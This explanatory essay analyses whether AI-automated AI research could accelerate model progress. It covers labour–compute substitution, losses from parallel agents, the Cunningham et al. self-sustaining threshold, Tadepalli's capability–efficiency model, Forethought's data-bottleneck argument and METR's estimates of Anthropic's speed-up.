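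OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. OpenAI reports that the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of the team's staff. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports 101 respondents.

These answers give a rough estimate of the elasticity. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as productive as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's labour by about 1.7 (1 divided by 0.6). The team would also give up 30% of its compute for that extra labour. With *a* = 0.5, these two trades imply a *p* of about −0.8, an elasticity of about 0.55 and a ceiling of just over 2 times.

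With *a* = 0.4, however, the same answers imply a *p* of about 0.1 and no ceiling. Small errors in what people said they would give up could also change the result. The survey shows that OpenAI's researchers value agents highly compared with both chips and colleagues, but not whether scarce compute would eventually hold the agents back.

### When extra agents repeat one another

Even with plenty of chips, a thousand agents may not achieve a thousand times as much as one. Epoch AI has pointed out that dividing work among many agents is itself a limit. Agents can duplicate one another's experiments, and someone has to combine their results.

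Agents built from the same model seem especially likely to duplicate one another's work. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did this even when they started from different ideas. Being able to read one another's results didn't prevent it, so a developer might have to assign each agent its own topic.

Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each designed from the results of the one before, and each requires a three-day training run. The project takes at least 30 days, however many agents work on it. More chips can shorten each run up to a point. Extra agents could instead prepare for every likely result or try several approaches at once, but much of that work would turn out to be unnecessary.

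Whitfill and Wu allow for these losses by raising total research effort to a power *λ* of at most 1. With *λ* = 1, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of research. With *λ* = 0.5, the same doubling raises the pace by only about 40%, and a ceiling of 16 times would drop to 4 times. They did not estimate *λ*, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

OpenAI already relies heavily on parallel work. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over 10% had run at least 16. These figures measure how long agents worked, so they could rise quickly even if much of the extra work was redundant. Agents that think faster may be more useful than additional copies, because copies have to coordinate with each other.

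### An experiment to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials. The most informative trial would vary labour and compute separately, because ordinary company records can't be used to separate their effects when developers usually increase both at once.

A developer could give many research teams the same model to improve and randomly divide them into four groups. One group would get normal budgets for agents and experiments, another ten times the agent labour, a third ten times the experiment compute, and the last ten times both. The agents would need their own chips, so that giving a team more labour didn't reduce its experiment compute. The developer would then use each team's method to train a larger model that no team had been able to test on, and measure how much compute the method saved.

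Each comparison would help to identify a different part of the formula. If extra agents and extra experiments work well only together, labour and compute are complements. Comparing the effect of adding only agents with that of adding only experiments would help to determine *a*. If parallel work caused no losses, the group with ten times as many agents and experiments should progress ten times as fast, whatever *a* and *p* are, so any shortfall would give an estimate of *λ*.

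Teams would need enough time to change how they work, because in a short trial they might still use agents as if labour were scarce. The trial should cover RL and new model designs as well as hyperparameter tuning, since the elasticity probably differs between them.

A tenfold difference in labour would be enough to detect a very low ceiling. With *a* = 0.5 and no losses from parallel work, extra agents alone would make research 1.8 times as fast if the ceiling were 2, and 3.2 times as fast if *p* were 0. With a ceiling of 32, however, research would be 2.8 times as fast, which is hard to distinguish from 3.2 because research results vary so much. Telling those two cases apart would probably take closer to 1,000 times the labour. A developer could afford that on a problem as small as the NanoGPT speedrun, but the answer might not hold for frontier models, where each experiment costs far more.

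## How fast can model improvement go with these bottlenecks?

One improvement to a model can wait for data, for review and for chips in turn, and when one of these waits shrinks, the others make up more of the delay that remains. Suppose a developer needs 100 days to find, test and adopt an improvement. Coding and analysis take 40 days, waiting for training runs takes 30, collecting human data takes 20 and human review takes 10. The developer then speeds up one step after another:

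| Step made faster, on top of those above | Days per improvement | Speed-up so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 1.0 |
| Coding and analysis, ten times as fast | 64 | 1.6 |
| Human data, four times as fast | 49 | 2.0 |
| Human review, twice as fast | 44 | 2.3 |
| Waiting for runs, halved | 29 | 3.4 |

Even instant coding would leave 60 days, so a tool better than the tenfold one could save at most four more. Halving the wait for runs always saves 15 days, which is a larger speed-up when the cycle is shorter. It would make the original cycle only 1.2 times faster, compared with 1.5 times at the end, when it cuts the cycle from 44 days to 29. Extra chips therefore become more valuable to a developer as agents take over the coding.

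### What the sum leaves out

In practice, the steps overlap. If people collect data during the training runs, the original cycle takes 80 days, and coding ten times as fast cuts it to 44 days, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Collecting data faster would then save no time, because the training runs take longer than the data collection.

The sum also treats every finished cycle as equally good. Suppose the faster review misses a serious fault in one cycle out of ten, and the developer has to discard that cycle's work. Each useful improvement then takes 44 / 0.9 ≈ 49 days, the same as before the review was sped up.

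The world's stock of AI chips is also growing, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). But the paper also cites growth of four to five times a year in the compute used to train notable models. If experiments have to grow along with the models, developers could wait longer for runs even as they buy more chips.

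Delays that don't depend on the tools also lengthen a fast cycle by a larger percentage. An 11-day pause in training, like OpenAI's in September, would add 11% to the original cycle but 38% to the 29-day one.

### When progress feeds itself

Every row of the table describes a one-time gain. A developer that cuts its cycle to 29 days and then stops improving its tools will not get any faster, and will probably slow down as the easy improvements run out. Progress keeps accelerating only if each better model speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

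Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. It depends on three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. (These are not elasticities of substitution.) The acceleration sustains itself if

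return to research × effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research > 1

Here "efficiency" means how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level of performance. The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

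They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Across past models, ECI has risen by about seven points with each tripling of training compute. They assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect, which makes the second elasticity 6.5.

They have almost no evidence on the last elasticity, the effect of capability on research, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

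1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

One more ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by about 15%.

The gain so far seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any benefit from AI tools in engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive with Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point:

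4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

(The 15% is a continuous rate. Compounded point by point, as the 9% is, it would be nearly 17%, so the shortfall is slightly larger than it looks.)

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. With these numbers, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. If growth in staff and chips produces a 1% gain in efficiency, the better models add enough research effort for another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. If staff and chips kept growing as before, efficiency could eventually improve more than twice as fast as it would without AI's help. If staff were really only twice as productive, the total would be about 1.4%.

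Shortages of judgement, compute and data affect different parts of this condition. A more capable model adds less to research if people have to check everything or chips are scarce. When good data is lacking, more efficient training does less to make models more capable.

The condition also leaves out money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. Including this feedback loop would make acceleration more likely, but the loop is slower because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

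### How firm is the 15%?

The threshold depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list differ widely. Putting each one into their formula, with the other values unchanged, gives these thresholds:

| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training, small models | 42% |
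| 2.5 times | Pre-training, frontier models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pre-training (used in the paper) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All of training | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough for acceleration. With the lowest, acceleration would be far off. That row may be the most relevant if many improvements only help in ever larger training runs, because a fixed supply of chips rules such runs out.

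The fourfold gain is no more reliable. It comes from a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is between two other models. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because its sample was small and because of how it framed the questions. Even if the fourfold figure were accurate for staff, the gain in research would be smaller, because research also needs compute.

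Growth in research effort is also uncertain, because developers don't publish how much they spend on running AI researchers. If that spending has grown quickly, total effort has more than tripled each year, so the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more to research than it used to, and the latest figures support this. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff reported twelvefold productivity in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5, or less than about 2.3 points if staff time accounts for only half of research effort. These are informal self-reports, so they can't establish that Anthropic has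 crossed the threshold, but the 9% now looks out of date.

### Acceleration in some skills but not others

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve training, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

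Narrow progress would probably extend to other work that a program can check, such as mathematics, games and much of programming. AI might solve long-standing problems in mathematics while barely improving at running a company. One possible reason is that many jobs have few recorded examples.

Reed predicts much the same split. He estimates that without the internet, teaching models to program as well as they do now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work still lacks comparable data, and he expects developers to fill the gaps one industry at a time, possibly by running businesses themselves.

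Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could also get past this limit if, while working to raise benchmark scores, it discovered a method that lets models learn new jobs from very few examples. Progress could then go from narrow to broad quite suddenly.

The same unevenness can stall the research itself. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient reduces total compute to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, a 1.8-times gain in efficiency. However much further that part improves, the gain stays below 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of burst a "growth spurt". Like the jumps in the apple-picking model, it ends unless AI learns to do the harder part too.

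### A shrinking share of work for people

The invented cycle assumes that certain steps always need people, but AI keeps learning to do more of them. Tadepalli (2026) includes this growing ability in a model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, because no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than a leading scientist in the field.

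Tadepalli uses "capability" to mean the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. "Efficiency" is how much useful work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If AI did its share of the tasks instantly, people would still have to do the rest, and the fastest possible pace compared with research by people alone would be

human-only share^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is about 0.61 in his main estimate. If only people can do half the tasks, research can go at most about 6 times as fast. At a fifth of the tasks, the limit is about 60 times. A ceiling that looks low today could therefore rise a long way as models improve.

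Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human-only share shrinks. He assumes a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people had to do half of the work, one doubling would cut their share to 20%, and two would cut it to 8%.

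Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, partly because training runs grew larger. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, so with a fixed supply of chips, a doubling would take more than nine months.

Research accelerates only if AI capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the work that people still have to do eventually limits the pace of research. If only capability improves, the developer spreads the same chips over more tasks, which leaves less AI labour for each.

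Tadepalli estimates a "return" for capability and another for efficiency, each of which has to be above 1. The return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). A return of 1.07 means that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the pace.

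In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both scores were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely limit, since it had the lower score in 80% of the simulations.

The model covers only AI replacing people's thinking and leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop the acceleration first. Ranking tasks by length is also doubtful for AI research. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said forming hypotheses was vital but quick, and a choice that takes an expert ten minutes may be harder to automate than a week of routine coding. If so, the share of tasks only humans can do will shrink more slowly than time horizons suggest.

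### Would a data shortage stop acceleration or only delay it?

Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks defines parity between AI and people at AI research as the point at which a developer would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought roughly estimates that at parity, with both working together, software would improve three times as fast as without AI and models overall twice as fast.

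Models at that point would probably still learn far less from each example than people do. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in over a lifetime. The later models would therefore struggle to master a new method that nobody had written about. Forethought calls this loss of ability a "paradigm tax". AI might fall behind people at using the methods it invented, even if it matched them on older ones.

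A developer could generate examples of each new method, or avoid that work by staying with familiar methods. Either choice would slow progress, as would having to improve data beyond human quality.

Forethought argues that these bottlenecks delay acceleration without preventing it, because they slow each step by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, AI would need four months to go from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made each step take 50% longer, the steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still be much faster than the first.

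But the handicap may grow. The first new methods will probably resemble ones people have written about, while later ones will build on work that only AI has done. As the standard rises, models may also have to think for longer to produce useful examples, which takes more compute. A commenter on the essay argued that research taste has to keep up as the field advances, so AI that learns slowly from few examples might be unable to maintain it.

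The stronger the acceleration would be without data problems, the more the handicap would have to grow to cancel it. In Forethought's example, the second step would have to take six months instead of one, so the handicap would have to grow from 1.5 on the first step to 6 on the second. But if the second step would have taken 3.6 months without data problems, only 10% less than the first, an increase from 1.5 to about 1.7 would be enough.

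Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is barely above the level required for acceleration, so the case where efficiency barely exceeds that level deserves as much attention as Forethought's case. Nobody has measured how the handicap changes from one generation of methods to the next.

The paradigm tax could also shrink. Thousands of copies of a model could practise a new method at once, while human experts would also have little experience with it. Forethought expects the tax to disappear once models learn from as few examples as people do. People at least show that such learning is possible. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's cars needed.

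Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the process take more than twice as long. This is a judgement call, and it applies only after AI reaches parity. Forethought accepts that data problems might significantly delay parity itself, especially if skills learned through RL carry over poorly from one research task to another.

Forethought also accepts that a different problem, the need for ever larger training runs, could stop the acceleration altogether. If algorithms would improve only half as fast without such runs, the return to software research would halve too, and halving a return close to 1 would leave no acceleration. Forethought reasonably counts this as a compute bottleneck, but this makes the claim in its essay's title, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, narrower than it might seem.

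### What the measured pace suggests

The most direct evidence so far is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's version of the ECI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

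Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR offered for that lower figure. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so its own trend could be the better guide.

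The measured acceleration also depends on the comparison period. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine news report, notes METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could therefore exaggerate the improvement. An acceleration confined to narrow skills would show up in the index and might look general.

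Different indices seem to measure different skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. He pays most attention to Anthropic's because programming skill matters more for starting a feedback loop. However, an index weighted towards programming is a poor guide to whether models are improving as quickly at other work.

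Models can also improve faster without AI doing the research. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, compared with a steady trend from 2023. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress once without making the next improvement come sooner.

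METR tried to separate these causes at Anthropic. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. By that estimate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in METR's main figure. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic's own estimates were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the documentation for a smaller Haiku model. Estimates based only on released models could miss recent progress, because METR also had scores for several unreleased ones. Thezvi writes that without those scores, someone could still argue that progress jumped once with the Mythos models and otherwise continued at its old rate.

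Thezvi also suggests that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. One year's data from one company is too little to support that extrapolation, especially when the lowest of METR's estimates shows hardly any acceleration.

Anthropic's automation index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the headline figure from September. To calculate it, Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take and rated how far AI had automated each one. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no other help, research would go at most 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Much of any twofold speed-up would therefore have to come from tasks that people still lead. This fits METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers mostly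 use AI as an assistant.

OpenAI's agents have doubled their success rate on short research tasks, but this doesn't show how fast its models are improving, because the tasks the agents still fail may be the ones slowing the work. OpenAI still describes its automated AI researcher as a goal for March 2028.

### Would better data settle the argument?

Developers could easily fill some of the gaps. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. They also want developers to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result, more than knowing all his other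 inputs would. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised in November that the company would report within weeks on its own pace of progress.

Toner and colleagues concluded from their workshop that new data may not settle the dispute, because people with different assumptions can each fit the same evidence to their view. If the pace of progress doubled, for example, someone who expects bottlenecks could treat it as a one-time gain from automating the easy work, while someone who expects an explosion could treat it as the start of one. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop with a strength of 0.56 could eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress, and a loop with a strength above 1 would also reach that pace before exceeding it.

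The weaker loop would eventually level off, while the stronger one would keep speeding up. But developers also speed up progress by adding chips and staff every year, so even several more years of acceleration might not show which kind of loop was at work.
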